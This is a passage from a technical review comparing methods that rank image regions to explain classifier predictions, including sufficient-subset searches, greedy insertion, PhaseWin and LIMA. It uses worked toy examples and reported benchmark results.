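|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Original network, chosen 10% | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| Original network, random 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| New network, trained on the chosen 10% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| New network, trained on a random 10% | 64.5% | 55.7% |

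Inception v3 lost little accuracy on its chosen pixels, but ResNet50 lost a lot. New networks also did fairly well with a random tenth of the pixels. This suggests that a tenth of a photograph's pixels hold plenty of ordinary information about the scene, and that untrained viewers may underestimate how much.

Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of a photograph's pixels to stay at least 90 per cent confident. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for traffic lights and street signs, they included sky. Across 1,000 photographs, they were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network depends heavily on backgrounds.

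Some of that pattern may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, where both methods were practical, Batched Gradient SIS selected pixels near the edges of the image more often than the original BackSelect did for the same kind of network. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is sufficient, whichever method found it. This shows that the network can classify an image from border pixels alone, but not that it relies on them more than on central pixels, because an equally sufficient subset might lie in the middle.

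They tried two remedies on CIFAR-10 and judged them mainly by whether the sufficient subsets grew, since people had classified larger subsets more accurately. The first was an ensemble, which averages the logits of several separately trained networks. Its subsets were larger than those of its members, probably because the average is high only when a subset contains the evidence that each of several networks uses. Ensembling five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.2 to 96.1 per cent.

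The second remedy was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It also enlarged the subsets. It lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points on ordinary images but raised it by 5 to 6 on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Neither remedy removed the problem. The human test used subsets from single networks, so nobody checked whether the larger subsets made more sense to people. A network trained to resist adversarial changes also had subsets that looked meaningless.

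### Following every valid removal

BackSelect keeps only one of the possible sets at each step, while *FocaLogic* (Zhao, Chen and Xu, 2026) can keep many. FocaLogic divides an image into regions with SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network. It tries removing each region from the full image and keeps every version that the classifier still assigns to the original class. It repeats this with each version it kept until removing any one of the remaining regions would change the prediction.

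FocaLogic then combines the final sets into a logical expression. Suppose the classifier outputs "bird" for the partial-overlap image whenever the score is at least 7. The head and the wing score 7 and the head and the branch score 7.5, and removing either member of either pair changes the class. The expression is

H AND (W OR B)

SIScollection would find only the head and the branch here. Its subsets can't share members, so it can't return the head and the wing after masking the head. In the exact-duplicate example with a threshold of 5, either the head or the wing is enough (H OR W), while both are needed for the bird whose parts count only together (H AND W).

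The method of Zhao and colleagues guarantees only that a final set of regions stops keeping the prediction if any one of its regions is removed. They also write that no smaller set outside the final ones keeps the prediction, but their own six-region example contradicts this. Its final sets include one with two regions and others with four. To reach the pair by single removals, the method must pass through a set of three that keeps the prediction, and that set is smaller than four but isn't final.

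Following every path can take exponential time, since 20 regions have about a million possible sets. Zhao and colleagues reduce the work by merging tiny regions, and they can also limit how many new sets each set produces. With a limit of ten, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of regions, and results stayed similar. They ran their main experiments without a limit.

Three measures summarise the final sets. Precision is the share of the visible area that lies on the labelled object, recall is the share of the object that is visible, and divergence is how much the final sets of one image differ from each other. The experiments tested five networks on one photograph from each ImageNet class. CLIP is a family of networks trained to match images with text.

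| | ResNet18 | ViT-L16 | CLIP-B16 | CLIP-B32 | CLIP-L14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divergence | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

On average, more than a quarter of the area that ResNet18 and ViT-L16 needed lay outside the object. ViT-L16, a vision transformer, had the highest divergence and the lowest recall, so it could more often classify an image from any of several partial views. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its global attention. The result appears to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that transformers tend to use parts jointly, while older convolutional networks can more often use one set of parts in place of another. The two studies used different regions and different tests of sufficiency, either of which might explain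 the conflict.

FocaLogic also detected a deliberately biased network. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten classes, three of which had a misleading pattern, such as coffee mugs that always stood against pure red. On images without the pattern, the network's precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.25, compared with 0.72 and 0.67 for the ordinary ResNet18. Grad-CAM heatmaps, however, often still highlighted the object. The bias may not account for the whole difference in precision and recall, because in another experiment, training on only ten classes was enough to lower both.

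### Ties, batch size and thresholds

Ties are common when the target score is a probability close to 1, because removing any one of many pixels barely changes it. The order then depends on an arbitrary rule in the software. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the pixels chosen for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected ties, and when they added random noise of about one millionth to the outputs before comparing them, the chosen pixels moved towards the centre of the images. Reading the first map as a description of the network would have led to the conclusion that the network relied on the bottom edge.

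For the exact duplicate, the tie-break affects only whether the wing or the head comes first, and the full collection contains both. The tie-break matters more if the search stops after one subset, as it did for CIFAR-10. Repeating the search with random tie-breaks would show whether a subset is one of many.

A larger batch saves time but makes the method more like a single-pass ranking, which it becomes when the batch contains all the regions. Rajabinasab and Zimek also suggest removing several features at a time to save computation, but they leave the effect on quality to future work. Batching does harm when it removes two copies of the same evidence together, though 100 unrelated pixels can be removed at once without harm.

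Choosing the members of a batch jointly avoids this problem. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) describes a method for systems that draw boxes around objects. It selects several patches at each step, accounting for their interactions with each other and with the patches already chosen. In the exact duplicate, removing the head and the wing together lowers the score by 8, while removing either one with the branch lowers it by only 2. A search over pairs would therefore start with the head and the wing, avoiding the mistake that the one-at-a-time loop makes on this bird. However, joint selection requires testing many more combinations at each step.

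The threshold can change which regions appear in the answer. Applying SIScollection to the partial-overlap bird gives the following subsets.

| Threshold | Sufficient subsets, in the order found |
|---|---|
| 5 | H; then W |
| 6 | H; then W and B |
| 7 | H and B |
| 8 | H, W and B |

At a threshold of 5, the branch is irrelevant and either the head or the wing is enough alone. At 7, the search returns the head and the branch, although the head and the wing would also reach the threshold. The classifier and the image are the same in every row, so a reported sufficient subset means little without its threshold. FocaLogic has no confidence threshold. It only requires the original class to stay in first place, and the first-place class can have a low probability when many classes compete.

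The same threshold is also easier for some networks to reach than for others, because some are overconfident. Carter and colleagues checked this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant so that the probabilities match the network's actual accuracy more closely. This scaling doesn't change which class comes first. With it, the average subset at a threshold of 0.99 grew from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the image for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2 to 8.3 per cent, but the number of test images that reached 0.99 fell from 9,048 to 23.

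## How do methods that add regions one at a time use the same idea?

Greedy insertion reverses the removal loop and takes the same number of model runs. It starts with every region hidden, adds the one that raises the score most, and rescores all the remaining regions after each addition. MoXI's insertion search is one example.

Greedy insertion and greedy removal fail on different images. In the exact-duplicate bird, greedy insertion adds the head first. The wing then contributes nothing, so the search adds the branch next, which is the best insertion order. But when the head and the wing count only together, neither raises the score of an empty image. The search then adds the branch first and the score goes 2, 2, 10, whereas adding the head and wing first would give 0, 8, 10. Greedy removal, which takes out the region with the largest drop first, handled this case but failed on the exact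 duplicate.

At every step, several recent methods measure both how much a region adds to the part of the image already selected and how much the unselected part loses when that region is removed.

### Less Is More

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, start from a single-pass ranking. They divide the image into a grid of patches, run an existing attribution method once and sort the patches by score. The highest-ranked patches form the first region, the next ones form the second, and so on. For bird photographs, 100 patches make 25 regions of four, and for faces, 784 patches make 98 regions of eight. The patches in a region can be scattered across the image. Two copies of the same evidence may also end up in one region, where the search can't separate them.

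The search then ranks these regions with a four-term objective. Three of the terms use the network's features, the list of numbers that its later layers compute for an image.

- Confidence is the certainty of a separately trained network about the image with only the selected regions visible.
- Effectiveness rewards variety. For each selected region, it takes the distance between that region's features and those of the most similar other selected region, and adds up these distances.
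- Consistency is the similarity between the features of the visible part and a target, which is either the features of the whole image or the classifier's weights for the class.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the image with the selected regions removed.

Chen and colleagues weight the four terms equally, and at each step the search adds the region that makes their sum largest. They compared the resulting order with the single-pass ranking that had supplied the regions. The strongest starting point was HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the classifier's output.

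| Images | Deletion area: HSIC | Deletion area: after the search | Insertion area: HSIC | Insertion area: after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A faces | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.569 | 0.575 |
| VGG-Face2 faces | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.669 | 0.671 |
| CUB birds | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.684 | 0.726 |

The search improved both areas for all six starting methods on all three datasets. Weak rankings gained the most. On Celeb-A, the search raised Grad-CAM's insertion area from 0.372 to 0.493.

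Chen and colleagues also looked for the causes of errors in 400 bird photographs that the classifier got wrong. They added regions in the order that best supported the correct species and recorded the highest probability the classifier gave that species. The average was 0.25 with HSIC, 0.45 with the search and 0.52 when the search used a plain 10 by 10 grid. The classifier therefore gave the correct species a higher probability when some regions stayed hidden, and they treat those regions as the cause of the mistake.

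It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from rescoring the regions. When Chen and colleagues ran the search on plain patches, without the starting map, it did worse than the single-pass HSIC ranking on correctly classified images in 11 of 12 comparisons. With a 10 by 10 grid on the birds, for instance, the insertion area was 0.616, against 0.684 for HSIC. This isn't a clean test of rescoring, because the search maximises four terms and not the curve itself, but it does show that much of the improvement depends on the starting map.

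On the Celeb-A faces, the effectiveness term alone gave an insertion area of 0.562, close to the 0.575 of the full objective, although that term contains no information about the target. The consistency term alone gave 0.229. On the birds, consistency was the better single term, with 0.691 against 0.638 for effectiveness.

The confidence term may also be unreliable on images unlike the training data. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, report that the insertion and deletion scores of existing methods of this type worsened by up to 40 per cent on such images. They keep the other three terms and replace confidence with an estimate based on how random changes to the network's weights affect its gradients.

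### Diminishing gains

Chen and colleagues justify the greedy search with a theorem about submodular functions. A score F is submodular if a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

F(A + i) − F(A) ≥ F(B + i) − F(B) whenever B contains all of A but not i

In other words, no two regions are synergistic in any context. If F also never falls when a region is added, and the empty set scores zero, then the k regions that greedy search picks score at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best set of k regions scores, as Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978.

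At any step, adding all k regions in the best set would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because gains diminish, the regions' separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one region would close 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does no worse, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

The partial overlap and the exact duplicate both satisfy the conditions for the guarantee, but the bird whose parts count only together does not. For that bird, greedy insertion picks the branch and the head as its first two regions and scores 2, while the head and the wing would score 8. Its score is 25 per cent of the best, well below the guaranteed 63 per cent.

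To claim the guarantee, Chen and colleagues had to show that their objective is submodular. They assumed that each region is so small that adding it barely changes confidence, consistency or collaboration. The differences between gains are then about zero for these three terms, and the inequality follows from the effectiveness term. But a region covers 4 per cent of a bird photograph, and the search relies on the changes in those three terms that the proof neglects.

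The effectiveness term doesn't always have diminishing gains either. Suppose three patches of sky have identical features, and a beak is at a distance of 1 from each of them. A set containing the first patch and the beak scores 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the third patch lowers the score to 1, because each patch of sky in the set now has a duplicate. If the second patch is already in the set, the score is 1 both before and after the third is added. The third patch's gain therefore rises from −1 to 0 as the set grows.

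### Why the two-sided score cannot be submodular

A more basic objection concerns the combination of consistency and collaboration. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, write G(X) for the response with only the regions in X visible and U for the set of all regions. The two-sided score is

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

The first term is high if X alone is enough to produce the response. The other two together give the drop in the response when X is removed from the full image. F is therefore high for regions that are both sufficient and necessary.

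Now add the score of X to the score of everything outside X. G(X) and G(U without X) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

F(X) + F(U without X) = 2G(U)

Whatever X gains, its complement loses. Gu and colleagues use this to show that F can be submodular only if it is additive. Another way to state submodularity is that, for any two sets A and B,

F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A or B) + F(A and B)

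where "A or B" holds the regions in at least one of the sets and "A and B" those in both. If F is submodular, the inequality must also hold for the complements of A and B. By the identity above, the score of each complement is 2G(U) minus the score of the original set. Substituting this changes the sign of all four terms, the constants cancel, and the inequality turns round:

F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A or B) + F(A and B)

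Both can hold only if the two sides are always equal, which means each region adds a fixed amount regardless of which regions are already included. So if the theorem did apply to F, greedy search would amount to sorting the regions once.

The proof doesn't cover the whole 2024 objective, which has two further terms. It also doesn't show that greedy search works badly. Gu and colleagues say greedy search succeeds because the response tends to rise as regions appear and because insertion curves give higher scores when gains come early. They also note that G itself need not be submodular. On one example image, the response of the detector Grounding DINO rose quickly and then levelled off during greedy insertion, as it would with redundancy. Florence-2's response rose faster and faster, as it would with synergy.

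### Pairwise interactions cancel

The two-sided score has a further property that matters for recomputation: it removes every interaction that involves only two regions. To see this, give each region a variable that is 1 when the region is in X and 0 when it isn't. If G has only fixed contributions and pairwise interactions, it is a sum of terms a·x, one per region, and b·x·y, one per pair, where b is the pair's interaction. In the complement of X, every x becomes 1 − x. A single region's term in F is then

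a·x − a·(1 − x) = 2a·x − a

and a pair's term is

b·[x·y − (1 − x)·(1 − y)] = b·(x + y − 1)

The product x·y has disappeared, leaving only a fixed contribution from each member of the pair. Whatever else is visible, adding a region raises F by

2 × (its own a + half the sum of its interactions with all other regions)

The expression in brackets is the region's Shapley value, because the Shapley value splits each pairwise interaction equally between its two members. If all interactions are pairwise, recomputing F after each addition therefore never changes the order, and regions are added in order of their Shapley values.

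The only interaction in the three birds is between the head and the wing, so they can serve as a check. In the partial overlap, the wing's gain on an empty set is 5 + 8.5 − 7.5 = 6. Its gain after the head is also 6, because F rises from 8 for the head alone to 7 + 8.5 − 1.5 = 14 for the head and the wing.

| | Gain in F from H, W and B | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | 8, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 1.5 |
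| Exact duplicate | 8, 8, 4 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Only together | 8, 8, 4 | 4, 4, 2 |

Greedy search on F gives the order H, W, B for all three birds. That is a best deletion order for the first two and a best insertion order for the third. F avoids the mistake that greedy insertion makes when the parts count only together, but like the Shapley values, it can't distinguish that bird from the one with the exact duplicate. The score of any set in one of these birds is 10 minus the score of the complement in the other, so the two scores are mirror images. F is the sum of a score and its mirror image, so it is the same for both birds. The same holds for any mirror-image pair, however many regions interact.

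Interactions of three or more regions can survive. For three regions that count only together,

x·y·z − (1 − x)·(1 − y)·(1 − z) = x + y + z − 1 − (x·y + x·z + y·z) + 2·x·y·z

Suppose regions i, j and k together add 8 points to G when all three are visible and nothing otherwise, while a fourth region, l, always adds 1. At the start, i, j and k each raise F by 8, and l raises it by 2. Once i is in the set, the gains of j and k fall to 0, so a search that rescores the remaining regions adds l next.

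| Order | G after each insertion | G after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| i, j, k, l (scored once) | 0, 0, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| i, l, j, k (scored again) | 0, 1, 1, 9 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Recomputation changes the order here but doesn't improve it much. The removal scores add up to 1 instead of 3, while the insertion scores add up to 11 instead of 17. Even F, summed over the four steps, is lower for the recomputed order (46 instead of 50), because the greedy step to l delays completing the trio.

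Gu and colleagues explain such effects with a general formula. The interaction of two regions in F is their interaction in G with X visible minus their interaction in G with everything outside X visible, leaving out the pair itself in both cases. It is zero if the interaction in G is the same in both contexts, but the softmax function can make it differ. In the earlier example with an additive logit, the interaction between two regions was +0.28 without a third region and −0.28 with it, so in F it is 0.28 − (−0.28) = 0.56 when X is empty. The order still wouldn't change in that example, because a region that contributes more to the logit always raises F more.

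### LIMA and unequal weights

The published objectives differ from plain F to varying degrees. In the 2024 objective, the consistency and collaboration terms sum to F plus a constant, where G is a similarity between features. The confidence and effectiveness terms have no removal part, so their interactions don't cancel. Much of the change between steps may therefore come from the similarity among the selected regions rather than from how the classifier combines them.

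LIMA, a successor method in *Less is more* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), departs further from F. It drops the starting map, uses superpixels or segments from SAM as regions, and calculates confidence from the classifier's own output probabilities. It gives consistency a weight of 20, collaboration 5, confidence 0.05 and effectiveness 0.01. A revised version of the paper states that the objective is not submodular and claims no guarantee for the search.

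With weights of 20 and 5, a pair's term becomes

20·x·y − 5·(1 − x)·(1 − y) = 15·x·y + 5·(x + y − 1)

so most of the interaction remains. The table applies greedy search to the three birds with G alone, with plain F and with LIMA's two main weights. In a tie, the head goes first.

| | G alone | Plain F | Weights of 20 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | H, B, W | H, W, B | H, W, B |
| Exact duplicate | H, B, W | H, W, B | H, B, W |
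| Only together | B, H, W | H, W, B | B, H, W |

Recomputation is useful again with unequal weights. When the head and the wing are exact duplicates, the wing's gain falls from 160 to 40 once the head is visible, which puts it behind the branch at 50. But unequal weights also bring back the weakness of greedy insertion, because the search starts with the branch when the head and the wing count only together.

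LIMA saves time by building the ranking from both ends. In each round, it scores all remaining regions and puts the best one at the front. It then takes the eight lowest-scoring regions, tests each together with those already at the back, and adds the one with the lowest score to the back. With 49 regions, the forward steps take 625 evaluations and the backward steps 180, for a total of 805, compared with 1,225 for ordinary greedy insertion. The number of evaluations still grows with the square of the number of regions, but Chen and colleagues found that LIMA's search was 1.6 times as fast as greedy insertion. Across eight models and six datasets, one of them audio, they report average improvements of 36 per cent in insertion and 40 per cent in deletion over earlier methods.

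The backward step measures a region's value mainly among other low-ranked regions, with the top-ranked regions hidden. A region that duplicates a top-ranked one can therefore still look valuable.

LIMA's heatmap also needs careful reading, because a region that adds a lot gets a much lower value than the one before it. The first region gets a starting value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the size of the change it causes in the sum of consistency and collaboration. If the head and the wing count only together, applying this rule to the bird's scores in the order H, W, B puts the wing 8 points below the head, although the two are interchangeable.

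The researchers also counted abrupt changes during insertion, which they defined as steps where the response moved by more than 0.5. In 1,000 correctly classified images per model, these steps were more common for models that were larger or had more pre-training. In another test, on the model ImageBind, sudden falls in the response were more common for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. These results are consistent with stronger interactions in these cases, but Chen and colleagues point out that a single region with a strong effect of its own could also cause an abrupt change.

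### PhaseWin

PhaseWin uses plain F with equal weights, and for classification its G is the class probability. Its aim is to produce nearly the same order as full greedy search with fewer runs. The search proceeds in phases:

1. **Anchor.** PhaseWin scores every remaining region and adds the best one, whose gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. **Pruning.** It compares the other gains from the same scan with two fixed fractions of the reference. Regions above the higher limit go on a shortlist, those below the lower limit leave the search, and the rest wait for the next phase.
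3. **Window.** It takes the best regions on the shortlist, 16 at a time in the ImageNet experiments, and scores only some of them again as the selected set grows.
4. **Deferral.** It adds a rescored region or postpones it. If the new gain is too small compared with the reference, the phase ends and another full scan begins.

The saving comes from relying on old gains. This is safe when gains can only shrink, because an old gain is then an upper limit on the new one, but synergy can make gains grow. If PhaseWin searched G alone on the bird whose parts count only together, the branch would be the anchor with a gain of 2, and pruning would discard the head and the wing, each with a gain of 0. Under F, the head and the wing gain 8 each and the branch gains 4, so the search keeps all three as long as its lower limit is below half the reference. In practice, Gu and colleagues set that limit so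 low that pruning rarely discards anything.

They tested the method on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, asking for 50 superpixels in each.

| | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area, full greedy | 0.824 | 0.653 | 0.793 |
| Insertion area, PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.767 |
| Deletion area, full greedy | 0.139 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
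| Deletion area, PhaseWin | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.156 |
| Runs, full greedy | 1,736 | 1,737 | 1,744 |
| Runs, PhaseWin | 872 | 951 | 908 |

On average, PhaseWin kept 95 per cent of the insertion area with 52 per cent of the runs. Each evaluation of F takes two runs, one with X visible and one with X hidden, so a full greedy search over 50 regions would need 2,550 runs. The figures in the table are lower, probably because the superpixel program returned only about 41 regions for a typical photograph. RISE used 5,000 runs and reached insertion areas of 0.636, 0.463 and 0.608 on the same three networks.

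For misclassified photographs, PhaseWin kept 93 per cent of greedy search's insertion area when the target was the network's wrong answer, and 87 per cent when it was the correct class. In about 13 per cent of the classification images, a region's early score poorly predicted its later contribution. Without these images, PhaseWin came within 2 per cent of full greedy search. Since pairwise interactions cancel in F, these unstable rankings must involve interactions among three or more regions.

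Gu and colleagues also argue that the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of regions. They assume that the regions fall into a few groups, and that the first region added from a group brings a large gain while later ones add little. The search then needs at most one more phase than there are groups.

However, the identity for complements limits this assumption too. Suppose every group has at least two regions, and X contains exactly one from each. X and its complement then both contain a region from every group, so each score includes the full value of the groups. The two scores must add up to F for the whole image, which includes that value only once, plus all the small later gains. Those gains must therefore make up at least half of the total, even if each later region adds little.

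The measurements don't establish how the number of runs PhaseWin needs grows with the number of regions. When Gu and colleagues went from 50 to 100 regions on detection images from the COCO dataset, PhaseWin's runs rose more than fivefold, from 537 to 2,853, while those of full greedy search rose about fourfold, from 2,549 to 10,100. But they also doubled the window and changed the stopping rule, and the theory requires fixed settings. In a test on image captions, PhaseWin needed about 1,400 runs with each of two ways of dividing the image, while greedy search needed 2,932 with one and 4,169 with the other, but each division was used with a different model.

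The ImageNet comparison doesn't include a baseline that ranks regions by computing F only once for each. This baseline would take about 100 runs for 50 regions, and it would give the same order as the full greedy search if only pairwise interactions mattered. Without it, the results show that two-sided searches beat RISE and similar maps on these curves, but not how much of the lead comes from rescoring the regions.

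### Searching images with billions of pixels

A microscope slide image can be more than 100,000 pixels wide, far too large for a search that tests every small region at every step. WaFR, the method in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026), instead starts with a 4 by 4 grid and replaces one square at a time with a coarse average of its contents. It finds the squares whose replacement lowers the classifier's score most, splits them into quarters and tests those in the same way, down to patches 224 pixels wide. It uses another 127 runs with random masks to rank the parts the search left unexplored.

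WaFR needed a median of 176 runs on lymph node slides. Danese and colleagues measured how well each map ranked tumour patches above other patches, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WaFR scored 0.949 and LIMA 0.725. h-Shap, which computes Shapley values over quarters of the image, scored 0.922, and the difference from WaFR was not statistically significant.

Unlike greedy insertion, WaFR removes each square from the otherwise complete image. This saves time partly by skipping recomputation, but Danese and colleagues warn that the method can therefore miss redundant or interacting evidence. In the exact-duplicate bird, removing a square that covered both the head and the wing would cause a drop of 8. If the next division put them in different quarters, the search would stop there or follow the branch.

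## Do recomputed rankings explain the classifier better, or only score better?

Greedy insertion adds whichever region makes the target score highest, and the insertion curve records that score. The area under the curve is the average of the recorded scores, so each step of the search maximises one term of the metric used to evaluate the ranking. Greedy removal takes out the region that lowers the score most, which minimises the next point on the deletion curve. PhaseWin's two-sided score equals, apart from a constant, the height of the insertion curve minus the height of the deletion curve. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients don't optimise any of these quantities, so a recomputed ranking has a built-in advantage over them on these tests.

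*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) bases its method on this circularity. Since researchers judge attribution methods by such metrics, the paper proposes using the metrics to generate the attributions.

### What the curves can and cannot establish

One defence of these methods is that every point on a curve is a real output of the classifier. If eight patches are enough to produce the prediction, that is true regardless of how the search found them. A method designed to find a small sufficient set is the right choice for someone who wants one.

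The circularity matters when people treat the area under a curve as evidence of something else, such as which regions the classifier relied on in the uncovered photograph. A set of regions can be enough to produce the prediction even if the classifier didn't rely on it, and the curves test only a tiny share of the possible sets.

To help settle the question, researchers can also train a classifier to rely on a known cue and check whether that cue ranks highly. They can score the ranking after replacing the hidden pixels in a different way than the search did. A harder test is to predict the classifier's score for combinations of regions that the search never tried, and a user study can show whether people can make such predictions from an explanation.

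BackSelect did well when checked against known DNA-binding patterns, FocaLogic did well on a planted bias, and structured attention graphs did well in a user study. But recomputation isn't the only difference between these methods and the ones they were compared with, so the results are only indirect evidence that it helps.

### When recomputing gives the worse order

Recomputing doesn't always find the better order, even by the measure it optimizes. The table compares greedy search with the single-pass Shapley order (H, W, B). Each total is the sum of the scores after each of the three steps, so a low total is better for deletion and a high total is better for insertion.

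| | Greedy search | Shapley order |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate, deletion | B, H, W: 8, 8, 0 (total 16) | 10, 2, 0 (total 12) |
| Exact duplicate, insertion | H, B, W: 8, 10, 10 (total 28) | 8, 8, 10 (total 26) |
| Only together, deletion | H, B, W: 2, 0, 0 (total 2) | 2, 2, 0 (total 4) |
| Only together, insertion | B, H, W: 2, 2, 10 (total 14) | 0, 8, 10 (total 18) |

Greedy search and the Shapley order each win twice, but the Shapley order wins by larger margins. Greedy search loses where removing or adding only one part of the pair has no immediate effect. The Shapley value of the head also includes contexts where the wing is already removed or already visible, so it captures an effect that greedy search can't detect at the first step. Recomputing gives a more accurate value for the current image, but the best next step may depend on later images.

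### Looking more than one step ahead

A greedy search that looks two steps ahead takes into account what each removal makes possible. It tries every ordered pair of removals, adds the two resulting scores, and carries out the first removal of the pair with the lowest total. For the exact duplicate, removing the head and then the wing gives 10 + 2 = 12, while removing the branch and then the head gives 8 + 8 = 16, so the search correctly starts with the head.

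A full ranking of n regions requires testing (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6 pairs. For 50 segments, that is 20,825 pairs, compared with 1,275 runs for the ordinary loop. A 14 by 14 grid needs about 1.25 million pairs. Two steps may also be too few. If the image had a third copy of the same evidence, removing any two copies would leave the score at 10, and the search would start with the branch again.

Beam search keeps several partial orders and extends them all. With a beam width of two, insertion on the bird whose parts count only together keeps the branch, with a score of 2, and the head, with a score of 0. At the next step, the head and the wing together reach 8. The computation grows in proportion to the beam width and is far less than testing all pairs would take, but weak regions can displace a useful one. Two branches worth 2 points each would displace the head at the first step.

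Removing or adding regions in pairs solves both bird examples, and merging regions first keeps the number of pairs manageable. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes such a method, CoPAIR, which merges 64 superpixels into about 16 groups by position and runs the classifier with each group alone. It then tests all 91 pairs of the 14 best groups. The best pair becomes the start of an insertion order, unless it adds little to the best single group. CoPAIR orders the superpixels in this starting set greedily, keeps only as many as it needs to reach 80 per cent of the set's score, and leaves the rest for greedy search to place later. The weakness is the merging, because a group can mix an important part with background or with a second copy of the same evidence.

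### Optimising the whole order

Another approach is to adjust all the steps of an order together. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, optimise a path of masks that leads from the original photograph to a neutral version, such as a blurred copy. At time 0 the mask covers nothing, and at time 1 it covers everything. A pixel's coverage can only increase, and the covered area grows at a constant speed. If F is the class probability, then

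retaining score = ∫ F(image at time t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

This is the area under the prediction curve when the least important content is removed first. The "dissipating score" is 1 minus the same integral, so it is high when the removal order destroys the prediction quickly. The method improves the order by following the gradient of the chosen score, smoothing the masks and reapplying its constraints after each step. Because the integral covers the whole removal process, a removal with no immediate effect can still come early if it makes later removals more effective. However, following the gradient can lead to an order that is better than similar orders but may not be the best overall.

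Sagemüller and Verdier found that the best retaining path often isn't even roughly the reverse of the best dissipating path. In some photographs, as with the exact duplicate, almost any part was enough to keep the class, so it hardly mattered which part was kept longest. Other photographs resembled the bird whose parts count only together, with predictions so fragile that removing one part first had much the same effect as removing another.

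Sagemüller and Verdier's experiments also show how a high score can mislead. Some masks cover little of importance but still change the output, as an adversarial attack does, and gradient methods find such masks easily. They varied the smoothing on 100 photographs, using a version that optimises a retaining and a dissipating path side by side. With weak smoothing, a distinct group of paths had very high scores, but this group disappeared when the smoothing filter reached 5 pixels. With stronger smoothing, the peak of the heatmap fell on the labelled object more often, and most often at 7 pixels. The settings that allowed the highest scores therefore produced worse maps by this measure.

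The measure is flawed because a classifier may really rely on the background. On 1,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, the peak hit the object 49 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for Grad-CAM, and Sagemüller and Verdier are unsure whether this is a deficiency. A search over 50 segments should be less prone to adversarial masks than one that can adjust every pixel, because it has far fewer patterns to choose from.

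In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri simplified the idea in *Saliency as a Schedule*. They adjust a single map of the image and lower a threshold on it to produce 20 nested masks, each showing one twentieth more of the picture than the last. The objective adds up the class's logits over all 20 masks, and it can also subtract the logits of the 20 complementary images. Earlier methods that optimise one mask need a tuned penalty to stop it from growing. This method needs no penalty because its objective includes all 20 mask sizes.

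Singh and Namboodiri hid pixels by blurring them while optimising the map, but in the test they replaced hidden pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding ones, so the test is partly independent of the search. For VGG16, the insertion area minus the deletion area was 0.615 on CIFAR-10, against 0.469 for the next-best method, and 0.526 on CIFAR-100, against 0.391. Across three datasets, two networks and three measures, their method fell behind in 3 of 18 comparisons, and those 3 were all on handwritten digits. The advantage therefore held when the fill changed, at least on 32-by-32-pixel images. But all four rivals were single-pass gradient methods, so the experiment can't show whether optimising the whole order is better than greedy search.

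### A ranking from one forward pass

MDA, the method of Walker and colleagues, optimises the order and the scores of a vision transformer's patches separately for each photograph, which takes many runs of the classifier. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) moves this work to a training stage. Its method, AHA, trains a second network, the explainer, to produce a map for each photograph whose order scores well on both curves.

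The difficulty is that sorting gives a gradient nothing to work with. A tiny change in one region's score usually leaves the order as it was, so the curves don't move. AHA gets round this with a soft form of sorting:

1. It divides the photograph into a grid and averages the explainer's map within each cell.
2. It compares each cell's score with a series of evenly spaced target values, one for each rank. The closer the score is to a target, the better the cell fits that rank.
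3. It turns these fits into a table of shares, in which a cell might hold first place to a degree of 0.7 and second place to a degree of 0.3. Repeated rescaling makes every row and every column add up to 1.
4. Adding a cell's shares of the first k places shows how strongly to cover it at step k of deletion, or reveal it at step k of insertion.
5. The classifier runs on the resulting images at 16 points along each curve, and the explainer's weights change so as to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area.

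The classifier stays fixed. The size and position of the grid change at random during training, and no cell is narrower than about 8 pixels, which makes it harder for the explainer to exploit the adversarial patterns described above. After training, the explainer needs one forward pass per photograph. It can also take a few refinement steps, adjusting its weights to the photograph using the classifier's responses to partly covered versions of it.

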